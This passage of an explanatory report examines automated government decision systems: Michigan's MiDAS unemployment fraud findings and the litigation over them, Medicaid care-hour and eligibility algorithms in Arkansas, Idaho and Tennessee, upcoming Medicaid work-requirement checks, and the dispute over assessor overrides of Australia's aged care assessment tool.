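An accused person could appeal to an administrative law judge within 30 days. The agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, but the notices did not mention this. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money. According to the agency's final figures, appeals resolved only about 7 percent of the fraud cases from the period.

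Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the fraud charge against him after the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He told Undark that he had called the agency "probably hundreds of times", and that when he finally reached someone, they told him he had missed the deadline. The state's auditor found that about 90 percent of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered. A university law clinic eventually took his case to a judge, who dismissed the charge, but by then Russell had declared bankruptcy and gone without some of his diabetes treatment.

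Even a prompt appeal might not stop collection. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He appealed the fraud finding the next day but did not separately appeal the overpayment finding, which was in another notice. His former employer confirmed in a letter that a payment he received in 2014 was for work done in 2013. The agency still took his tax refunds in June 2015. It cancelled both findings that September, three weeks after he sued, and later returned the money.

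In a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, several residents and a legal advocacy centre challenged the whole system under due process, the constitutional requirement of notice and a fair chance to be heard before the state takes someone's property. In January 2017, Judge Robert Cleland ordered the state to stop collecting debts from the MiDAS period until staff had reviewed and affirmed each one, the Associated Press reported. The parties settled within weeks. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency said it would keep contacting claimants by post as well as email, obtain wage records that matched earnings to particular weeks, and delay collection during appeals.

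The review mattered more than the new procedures to people who had missed the deadline, because the agency now had to look at findings that nobody had appealed. In 2016 the governor's office had said that state law prevented it from reopening cases more than a year old, though Levin replied that the Department of Labor disagreed, according to Michigan Public (2016). By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

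But the review did not clear everyone it should have. The agency had accused Carmelita Colvin of fraud in 2014 after her employer reported that she had quit. A sheriff's office then refused her a job because of the fraud charge and the debt, and a judge did not dismiss her case until early 2020. In March 2020, the head of the university clinic told state senators that the agency was probably still pursuing close to 20,000 people accused through MiDAS.

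### Can officials and contractors be liable?

Cahoo and four others sued agency officials and private companies in March 2017, in *Cahoo v. SAS*. They relied on a federal law that allows claims against people and companies who violate constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. The officials argued that they were immune because no earlier court had ruled on a computer system like this one. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected the argument because accepting it would let officials violate established rights simply by adopting new technology. The court also wrote that "MiDAS did not create itself" and refused to let the officials blame the software.

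FAST and CSG, the two companies still in the case by 2020, said that the agency had made all the decisions. Lawson accepted that the agency had final authority, but in 2021 he ruled that a jury could still find the companies partly responsible. CSG had researched the policies, recommended income spreading and supervised the project, so it could have foreseen wrongful findings. Lawson thought FAST had the stronger argument because it seemed to have little control over the policies. But it had built a system that gave people almost no chance to be heard, and had promised that its templates would comply with federal and state law. He rejected the argument that following the state's instructions was a defence.

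His ruling established only that the claims against the two companies could go to trial, not that either was liable. It suggests that a company might not avoid responsibility for an unlawful government system by showing that the government specified it. Lawson also allowed claims to proceed against Moffett-Massey and Geskey, mainly over the inadequate forms. In June 2023 a divided Sixth Circuit panel sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury, as Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*.

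### Bauserman and the $20 million settlement

Bauserman had sued the agency itself in state court in September 2015, on behalf of everyone in his position. Michigan law gave people six months to bring such a claim, and the parties disagreed about when that period began. The first court counted from the date the agency cancelled its finding. An appeals court counted from the original notice, which would have ruled out Bauserman's own claim. The Michigan Supreme Court heard the case in October 2018. In April 2019, it unanimously held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the period began when the state first took someone's property.

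Bauserman had therefore sued in time, but his fellow plaintiff Karl Williams had not. The agency had been garnishing Williams's wages since at least May 2014, so he needed to act by that November, about nine months before the agency switched off the automatic findings. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the state was still garnishing Williams's wages. It also reported that the state's lawyer had acknowledged at an earlier hearing that the time limit could produce a "harsh result".

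The state then argued that it did not owe damages because people could already appeal under the unemployment law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in its second ruling, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority held that people can claim money for a violation of the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. It found an appeal over benefits inadequate because the plaintiffs were challenging how the agency had used MiDAS to take their property. Justices Viviano and Zahra dissented because they thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. Justice Clement also dissented. She would have kept a test that lower courts had been using, which she thought ruled out damages in this case. The argument for leaving such rights to the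 legislature has some force, but under either dissenting approach, people whose money the state had returned would have received no damages under the state constitution for the time they went without it.

The parties then settled for $20 million. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, the class was limited to people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. This excluded anyone whose wages or refunds the state had begun taking during MiDAS's first 17 months, and anyone who was accused but paid nothing. The Court of Claims gave final approval in late January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The average share was roughly $6,700 before legal costs. The class had about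 3,000 members, compared with almost 50,000 people covered by the agency's review.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and has cut the period for making a finding from six years to three. Legislation in 2017 also reduced the penalties, improved the notices and gave people accused of unemployment fraud a right to free legal representation. Trained staff have made the fraud decisions since August 2015, but the agency kept MiDAS for its other work. It later hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement and planned to have it running by 2025.

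## Medicaid care hours and eligibility in three US states

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. The federal government and the states pay for it together, and each state runs its own version under federal rules.

Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings mostly concerned money that people had already received. In Medicaid, software can determine how much help a disabled person gets next month or whether they have health insurance, so an error can do serious harm before anyone hears an appeal. People in Arkansas, Idaho and Tennessee challenged such systems in court on different legal grounds.

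### Arkansas: care hours by group

Medicaid pays for attendants who help disabled and frail people dress, bathe and eat, so that they can live at home. In Arkansas, nurses at the state's Department of Human Services used their discretion to decide how many hours of help each person received. In January 2016 the department merged two older programmes into ARChoices and began to set the hours with a classification algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs).

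The algorithm's authority came partly from the federal government. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. The department then adopted a state rule authorising RUGs.

Under the new system, an assessor put a standard set of questions to each person and entered the answers. The formula sorted the programme's 8,800 recipients into groups by their diagnoses and answers, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, and each group came with a set number of hours. Most people could get fewer than 40 hours a week, with more for those who, for example, relied on a machine to breathe. The assessor could no longer add hours for someone who plainly needed them. (Australia later took a similar power away from its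 aged care assessors.)

Such a system can turn a small difference in answers into a large difference in care. Suppose an assessor rates how much help a person needs with eating, moving in bed and using the toilet, and the program adds up the ratings. If the higher of two groups starts at 11 points, a person with 10 gets the lower group's hours, although their needs are almost the same as those of a person with 11. In Arkansas, someone could lose dozens of hours of care a month if an assessor rated them three instead of four on a handful of questions, and two careful assessors could easily disagree by that much.

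Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas who represented recipients, said the formula had cut most people from about eight hours of care a day to about five, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43 percent.

The litigation also uncovered coding errors. The company that installed the software had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes-related problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, in most cases lowering their hours. Recipients could hardly have found these errors alone, because neither the answers nor the final number of hours would have shown them.

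### Ledgerwood and the missing notice

In 2016, the department reduced the hours of recipients including Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. Both sued in federal court that year, in a case before Judge Marshall. In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six other recipients also sued in state court, on different grounds. Arkansas law requires an agency to notify the public before it adopts a rule, and they argued that the department's notice had not given enough detail about RUGs.

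In February the state court temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven and cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). It agreed that the recipients faced irreparable harm and were likely to win. It also held that they did not first have to go through the department's own appeals, in which officials would probably have checked only whether the department had applied the formula correctly.

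On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice did not mention the specific nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in the state until it properly adopted a rule. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative council approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The next week Griffen found the department in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

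For a time, the state could use neither the algorithm, which a state judge had forbidden, nor the nurses' judgement, which the federal agency CMS had ruled out. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that a CMS official had told the state by email that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". CMS had approved no alternative to the algorithm and said it would not approve a "subjective methodology".

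The department appealed and took RUGs through the full rule-making process. This time recipients knew what the rule would do and came to tell legislators. Two public health committees recommended against it. Another panel let it go forward, but one member called RUGs "not the system we want". In January 2019 the department replaced RUGs with a new assessment and a set of standard times for tasks such as bathing, which staff add up to calculate a person's hours. Under a later Arkansas Department of Human Services rule, benefits continue automatically during an appeal unless the recipient opts out.

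### Idaho: a budget formula built on bad data

Idaho's system calculated a yearly dollar budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. They were in a Medicaid programme that pays for care at home or in the community for people who would otherwise qualify for an institution. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho described the calculation in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016).

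An assessor interviewed the person, usually with a relative or guardian, and ticked boxes on a six-page form. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted a set amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for her other needs to reach the total.

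The participant then had to draw up a care plan that cost no more than the total. If an official rejected the plan, the participant could ask for a hearing, but the hearing officer could not change the budget. One of two programme managers could raise it, but only if the person's "health and safety" required more, and managers gave no reasons when they refused. The phrase "health and safety" came from a 2011 state law, and neither the legislature nor the department had defined it.

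The department had once offered a fuller human review, known as reconsideration, which led to an increase in 62 percent of cases. It abolished that review. (Like the results of Michigan's fraud appeals, that is not an error rate for all cases.)

The lawsuit began after the department cut budgets in 2011, by as much as 42 percent according to the complaint quoted in Courthouse News. Winmill stopped the cuts because the notices did not explain them, and in 2014 he extended the protection to everyone in the programme. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the department argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected that argument and upheld the injunction.

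By 2016 the plaintiffs' lawyers had examined how the department built the formula. The department had started with the records of 3,512 participants from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In another 643, the person's Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. Some of the rest contained incomplete or implausible entries, including a budget of $24 million for one participant. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. Nobody found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the others lacked essential assessment data.

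Winmill put the loss at 66 percent of the original sample, but that figure is correct only for the records left after the first 1,300 were lost. Of all 3,512 records, 79 percent were lost. The sample also had too few people from the Caldwell area, where a change in record-keeping had left gaps in the data.

The department replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result, and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill accepted that both points might be true, but reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found, and that the average did not help someone whose own budget was too low. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or hundreds of people. The department knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. A manager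 testified that lawyers had advised the department to halt testing during the case.

### Why Idaho's system violated due process

American courts decide what procedures the constitution requires by weighing three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing process is to take it away wrongly, and what better safeguards would cost the government. Because the formula was inaccurate, appeals were more important as a safeguard, and Winmill found them badly inadequate. Participants did not know what standard they had to meet or why they had failed. The manager was asked how the department made sure that people without a family or an advocate could appeal, and answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and the department paid nobody specifically to help them appeal.

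Assessors scored each participant's abilities and behaviour in a booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The booklet was the most important evidence, but participants could only look at it. The department did not let them copy it or present it at a hearing, because the publisher feared losing sales and wanted to keep the questions confidential. Winmill thought a protective order could deal with most of those concerns.

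He also held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their property arbitrarily. He gave the department 90 days to submit four plans: to improve the formula and test it regularly, to define "health and safety", to let people use the booklet in appeals, and to find a competent representative for every participant before confirming a cut. He did not order a particular repair to the formula because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it.

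A partial settlement had already given the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget formulas. Later in 2016 the parties settled the remaining class claims. The department agreed to design a new system with an outside consultant and advice from participants, keep existing budgets in place in the meantime, and write clearer notices. The court expected that the design might take two years, according to Courthouse News. The ACLU of Idaho, which brought the case, reports on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state has yet to introduce a fair system and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. Until the new system is in place, the settlement protects people from a bad formula mainly by freezing their budgets, which helps less when a budget was already too low.

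### Tennessee: automatic loss of coverage

Tennessee's system decided whether a person had Medicaid at all. The consulting firm Deloitte built the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS) for TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, which launched it in 2019. Unlike TennCare's older software, TEDS could decide eligibility overnight without human involvement, by applying a long series of programmed rules. Each month before the pandemic, TennCare processed about 100,000 annual renewals and another 200,000 checks prompted by new information about a member. If a member did not respond or appeared not to qualify, TEDS generated a notice with the date their coverage would end.

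On August 26, 2024, in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that TEDS had wrongly ended coverage for people who still qualified. Several of the faults concerned Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit. People who receive SSI get Medicaid automatically in Tennessee. Some disabled people keep Medicaid after they lose SSI, for example because they start to draw Social Security on a parent's work record. For months, TEDS did not consistently load the data that identified this second group. Until 2020, workers had to look for the data elsewhere in the system, and they did not always do so.

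Michael Hill was one of the people affected. When TennCare moved his records into TEDS, the system put him in the wrong category, counted too much of his income and found him over the limit. His sister appealed in May 2019. TennCare promised a hearing without giving a date, then ended his coverage while the appeal was still open. It restored the coverage in October, after lawyers intervened, and accepted in April 2020 that he had qualified all along.

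The transfer also merged some families' cases. DiJuana Davis's household shared an old case number with another household, so TennCare combined the two and sent her letters to the wrong address. When nobody answered, TEDS ended coverage for Davis and her five children, and she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way to identify the other families it had mixed up and relied on them to appeal or reapply.

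Appeals were a poor safeguard because TennCare's notices gave people so little useful information. In every notice, TennCare said it had considered the person for different kinds of coverage, which was misleading if TEDS had skipped some of them. More than 179,000 people received notices that cited a 95-page collection of rules instead of the specific rule behind the decision. Kimberly Hagan, the official in charge of eligibility, admitted that federal law required a specific citation but said other changes to the system had seemed more urgent. The notices also left out that people who sent missing documents within 90 days could get their coverage back without a gap.

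TennCare closed appeals that, in its view, did not identify a factual mistake. Carlissa Caudill, who had advanced lung disease, lost an appeal this way in September 2019. She received SSI, but the form TennCare had sent her did not ask about it. She went without coverage for two months and put off treatment because she could not pay. TennCare later backdated her coverage, which would have paid the bills if she had gone to the doctor. Under another policy, TennCare denied people a hearing if they argued that a notice had never arrived, as had happened to Davis.

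Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He did not accept every claim, finding, for instance, that the plaintiffs had not proved that TennCare lacked any system for accommodating disabled people. Not all of the harm was automated. In 2023 a TennCare worker mistakenly ended the coverage of a paralysed man who needed 11 hours of nursing a day.

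Before the ruling, the state had objected that the plaintiffs wanted the court to reinstate hundreds of thousands of people who had given no evidence. Crenshaw left the remedy open and ordered the parties to mediate the scope of an injunction, according to the law firm Selendy Gay (2024), which represented the plaintiffs. There appears to have been no appeal or remedial order since. During the lawsuit, TennCare began checking with the federal government before relying on data indicating that someone had lost SSI, and in December 2022 it stopped citing the 95 pages.

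### How far each legal ground reaches

The Arkansas plaintiffs did not have to prove that RUGs was inaccurate, because the department had skipped a step in adopting the rule and Griffen could stop it from using the algorithm on anyone for that reason alone. But a department that loses on this ground may adopt the same formula again with a better notice, which would not have corrected the code for cerebral palsy. The second round of rule-making mattered because recipients could object while legislators could still act. Without that political pressure, the department might soon have been using the algorithm again.

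Due process allowed Winmill to examine the Idaho formula and to demand reasons, written standards and help with appeals, but not to decide how much care anyone should get. He wrote that he was "not requiring perfection", and he refused to rule that cutting necessary services for budgetary reasons was automatically unlawful. An accurate formula with clear notices could still produce budgets that many people would find too low, and due process would give them little basis for a challenge.

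In Tennessee, the law specified who qualified for Medicaid, so the court could compare the system's results with the right answers. This is the most direct way to challenge a wrong output, but it is much less useful in a dispute over care hours if no statute sets how many hours a person with given needs must receive. The remedy is also limited, because federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay for past losses. The Tennessee plaintiffs wanted TennCare to restore coverage from the ruling onwards and to tell people how to ask the state for benefits they had missed. They did not ask for damages.

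### Work requirement checks from 2027

States are now building a much larger set of automated checks. A 2025 federal law makes Medicaid for many adults conditional on work, and states must generally apply it from January 1, 2027. Under CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), adults aged 19 to 64 in the affected groups must work, volunteer or take part in a work programme for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month, which takes 29 hours at $20 an hour. Parents of children under 14 and people who are "medically frail" are among those exempt. The affected part of Medicaid insured nearly 20 million people last year, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

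States must check compliance when people apply and when they renew, which will now happen twice a year. Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026) quotes Dan Brillman, the federal Medicaid director, as saying that people should not have to "track down paperwork" if the state's data can show that they work or are exempt. Used that way, an automatic match can only help the person. But while payroll data may confirm a shop assistant's wages, it is unlikely to cover a self-employed cleaner or a volunteer at a food bank. If the state cannot verify compliance, it must send a notice, and the person, as with Robodebt, has to make up for the gap in the records. They have 30 days to prove that they comply or are exempt, after which the state may deny or end coverage.

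Federal rules let states accept a person's word for the first year, but at least six are demanding documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). States have also had to rush their preparations, because CMS issued its rule only seven months before the deadline. Pradhan and Liss (2026), in *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems*, reported complaints that the rule had upended months of work on the states' computer systems. A contractor that helps run several states' systems told the Associated Press that some states were vulnerable because their software was decades old. Medicaid could run into the same trouble as food assistance, where Congress expanded an existing work requirement in the same law. About half as many people in Arizona receive food assistance as in June 2025, and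 state officials attributed the drop to their own trouble carrying out the new rules.

On November 13, 2026, CMS offered states an optional six-month delay in enforcing Medicaid work requirements. States that accept must still run the checks from January, but they need not deny or end anyone's coverage solely over the work requirement until July 1, so a failed check will not be binding before then. A state could use that time to contact a sample of the people its system would have removed and find out how many had been working or were exempt. Idaho never ran this kind of test. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) notes that many people who would have lost coverage because they could not navigate the process will keep it only temporarily.

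States have until December 11 to decide whether to delay enforcing the Medicaid work rules. By late November, about a dozen had said they would. *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) lists California and Connecticut among them. Nebraska has enforced the rules since May, and Iowa told the Associated Press that it would not delay its December 1 start.

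## Australia's aged care assessment tool

Since November 1, 2025, a computer program has set the budgets for older Australians' government-funded home care. The program is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that an assessor fills in for each applicant. As in Arkansas, the assessor cannot raise the result, even if they think it is far too low.

Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt. The comparison is only partly fair. Robodebt issued debts that no official had checked, using a method with no legal basis. In aged care, a trained assessor has dealt with the applicant, and the law prescribes how to calculate the result. The dispute is mostly about whether someone who knows the case should be able to correct the calculation.

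### From an interview to a budget

The assessor records what the applicant can do and what help they already have. Where needed, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, of the kind doctors use to measure mobility or memory. According to internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, the algorithm then works in three layers. It first identifies the person's abilities, then accounts for how well their needs are already met, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar needs.

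Suppose two women both have trouble washing and cooking. One lives with a daughter who helps every day, and the other lives alone. The second layer should give the woman who lives alone a higher result, because more of her needs are unmet. If she also has a condition that complicates her care, the third layer may raise her result further.

The tool's output is one of eight funding levels in a programme called Support at Home, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing help at home. Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from a commercial care website, gives the yearly budgets that applied from November 2025. The last column below is calculated from these budgets.

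| Level | Yearly budget | Gap to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$10,731 | A$5,303 |
| 2 | A$16,034 | A$5,931 |
| 3 | A$21,966 | A$7,731 |
| 4 | A$29,696 | A$10,001 |
| 5 | A$39,697 | A$8,417 |
| 6 | A$48,114 | A$10,034 |
| 7 | A$58,148 | A$19,958 |
| 8 | A$78,106 | none |

A person placed one level too low therefore loses between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 worth of care a year. People who already had a package under the previous programme kept their funding when Support at Home began, so the tool mainly affects new applicants and people who need reassessment.

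A second algorithm assigns each applicant a priority category, which affects how soon they receive the funding, so a person given the right level of funding can still wait too long for it. Many have already waited for the assessment itself. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

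The applicant then receives a notice of decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025) lists the notice's contents as a summary of the applicant's needs and goals, the classification and budget, and the approved services. The list does not include an explanation of how the answers produced the classification.

### How assessors lost the power to override

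The tool's authority comes from an act, a set of rules and a manual. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires officials to classify applicants according to criteria, methods or procedures set out in rules. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, signed those rules, the *Aged Care Rules 2025*, on September 23, 2025. Section 81-10 of the rules contains the criteria for each classification level. The department then told assessors in a manual what they could and could not change.

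The department released version 8.1 of the manual on October 31, the day before the new system began. The manual limited overrides to a few situations, such as recommending short-term rehabilitation, end-of-life care or a move into a care home. Assessors were not to use the override function to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from 3 to 4. The software still had the function and asked for a reason when an assessor used it, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise any breaches with the assessors' employers.

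Officials prepared talking points for calls to those organisations on the same day. According to the talking points, the assessor "must" accept the tool's result for ongoing home support, and this followed from "clear legal guidance". The officials also drafted answers to likely questions. For a question that began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", the suggested reply was that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the questionnaire, and that the department would monitor the algorithm. Another drafted answer was that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people.

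Paul Scarr, an opposition senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules, objected in *Senate Speech* (2026) that section 81-10 does not mention overriding assessments. He told the Senate that nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would prevent assessors from departing from the result. But a rule can remove discretion without mentioning it. If the rule places everyone who meets certain criteria in level 3, an official who thinks level 4 would be better has no legal basis for choosing it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to substitute their own decision. Changing the guidelines to allow overrides would therefore probably not be enough to restore that power.

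Scarr's complaint about scrutiny is stronger. In an internal email in October 2025, an official wrote that the rules spelled out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the equations for the third. Parliament's committee therefore could not tell from the rules exactly how the program would classify someone.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has also described the decision in two ways. In an email of October 14, 2025, officials wrote that assessment delegates, who hold the legal power to approve care, would make classification decisions based on the information in the tool. But the department's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025), published under section 583 of the Act, lists ongoing home support classifications as automated. The applicant gets the same result either way, but the difference could matter in court. If a delegate is the decision-maker,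 a judge might ask, as in *Pintarich*, whether the delegate reached any conclusion of their own.

### What the 2023 trial tested

The department often defends the algorithm by pointing out that it is based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The department collected the data, 22,002 results in total, to design a classification system. The results came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors used the new questionnaire with older people.

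The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed for the department whether the data were complete, reliable and representative enough for that purpose, and found some gaps. Assessors had used the incontinence and depression scales in fewer than 3 percent of cases, probably because most people did not meet the criteria. They had also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The data therefore contained much less information about some conditions than one would expect from such a large trial.

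Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding, and it called such a trial period prudent. It did not review the model the department was building from the data, and it wrote that whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was "out of scope". It also urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely solely on the firm's opinions.

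The department has since cited more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it used to change the classification algorithm. This is a serious answer to the complaint that the algorithm rests on a three-month trial. But *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the Ombudsman's reply that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reported that a Senate hearing revealed the department had never trialled the algorithm itself before the rollout. That can be true even though thousands of people took part in the 2023 trial, because a trial can test a questionnaire without testing the formula that converts its answers into funding.

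The department did not restrict overrides until just before the launch, so assessors presumably had more freedom to override the tool's result in 2024–25. If so, records of how often they did, and whether they usually raised or lowered the level, would be better evidence of the tool's accuracy than the number of assessments.

### Consistency against clinical judgement

The government's main argument is fairness. If one assessor is more generous than another, two people with the same needs receive different budgets, and the person who receives less may never know. With a fixed formula, people with similar abilities and circumstances should receive the same funding wherever they live. An override would bring back some of the variation. Aged care money is also limited, so if assessors mostly used the override to raise budgets, the programme would cost more or other people would wait longer.

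Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, carried the most detailed criticism of the measurements. Each of the 11 clinical tools has an error rate, and the errors compound when the assessment tool combines their results. If each test were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, the chance that four tests were all right would be about 81 percent, and the chance for all 11 would be about 57 percent. This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because assessors use only the tests that a case requires, some errors cancel out, and a small error may leave the person at the same level. A clinician who relied on the same tests would inherit the same errors, but could notice that a score did not fit the person and act on that if the rules allowed it.

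The same article noted that no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict which services people later use or what happens to them. Without such studies, neither side can show how accurate the tool is. The article also suggested that the algorithm may systematically allocate less funding than experts would, especially to people with cognitive, safety or complex care needs. A formula that consistently underfunded people with dementia would be unfair to them even if it treated them all alike.

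Motor neurone disease is one of the critics' main examples. It progressively weakens the muscles, often quickly, so a person who can still walk and dress at an assessment may need far more help a few months later. A doctor or nurse would normally plan for this decline, but a score based mostly on present abilities may not account for it. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argued that an investigation limited to complaints would miss the central problem, the algorithm.

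Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets, and the examples don't show how common incorrect results are. It would still be useful to know what the cases have in common, because if many involve the same few diagnoses, the department could fix the formula for everyone.

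In April 2026 the department attributed wrong results to the human assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point". Some results are surely wrong because an assessor entered a wrong answer, and the department allows a delegate to request a correction within 42 days. A correction does not help when every answer is accurate and the level is still too low. The assessor can then either accept a result they believe is wrong or enter answers they know are untrue, and untrue answers would corrupt the data the department uses to check the algorithm.

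Allowing overrides would also cost less here than in most of the earlier cases. Checking Robodebt's notices would have required a large new staff. In aged care, the government already pays human assessors, and in December 2024 it awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments. The assessor has already gathered the facts, so recording a different level and the reason for it would take little extra time. The drawbacks would be less consistency and perhaps higher spending.

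### What a request for review can change

An applicant who disagrees with the classification has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. A registered supporter, such as a relative, may also ask. The department's guidance does not give the assessor this right, although the assessor may be the first to notice an error.

The number of disputed assessments had risen to around 800 by the end of March 2026, according to *Aged Care Assessment Failures Escalate as Review Requests Surge* (2026), a statement by the opposition politician Anne Webster. If assessors worked at the pace of 2024–25, they completed roughly 80,000 assessments in those five months, so about 1 percent led to a dispute. As in Michigan, a low rate is weak evidence that the other results were right. Many applicants are frail, and the notice gives them little help in finding an error.

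Aged Care Guide later reported how 541 requests had ended:

| Outcome of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers therefore changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions they affirmed or altered, but only 24 percent of all 541. The first figure is high enough to suggest real problems in the cases people pursued but, like the results of Michigan's appeals, it is not an error rate for all decisions. The large number of withdrawals is hard to interpret, since people may have given up, accepted an explanation, or obtained a new assessment.

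Reviewers presumably must follow the same section of the rules as assessors. If so, they can correct a wrong answer and recalculate the level, but they cannot decide that the formula does not fit the person. The Arkansas Supreme Court had the same concern about that state's internal appeals.

### The Ombudsman's report and the override bill

In February 2026, Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). The Ombudsman opened a formal investigation in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government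 to restore human oversight.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors override the algorithm if they believed it had underestimated someone's needs or priority. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reported that the bill would also require notices to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. The reassessments matter because an override helps only future applicants. People whom the tool had already placed too low would otherwise have to rely on a review, and for many the 28-day limit for requesting one had long passed.

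The Senate passed the bill on July 2, 2026, with the support of the Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The House does not seem to have voted on it, so it has no legal effect for now.

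Rae tried to limit the damage by promising that the government would devise its own form of human oversight for contested results. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee such oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) said the concession had failed to calm critics. In August the Senate passed a motion calling for the automated assessments to be scrapped. The Australian Greens welcomed the motion in *Labor humiliation*, though such motions express the Senate's opinion and do not change the law.

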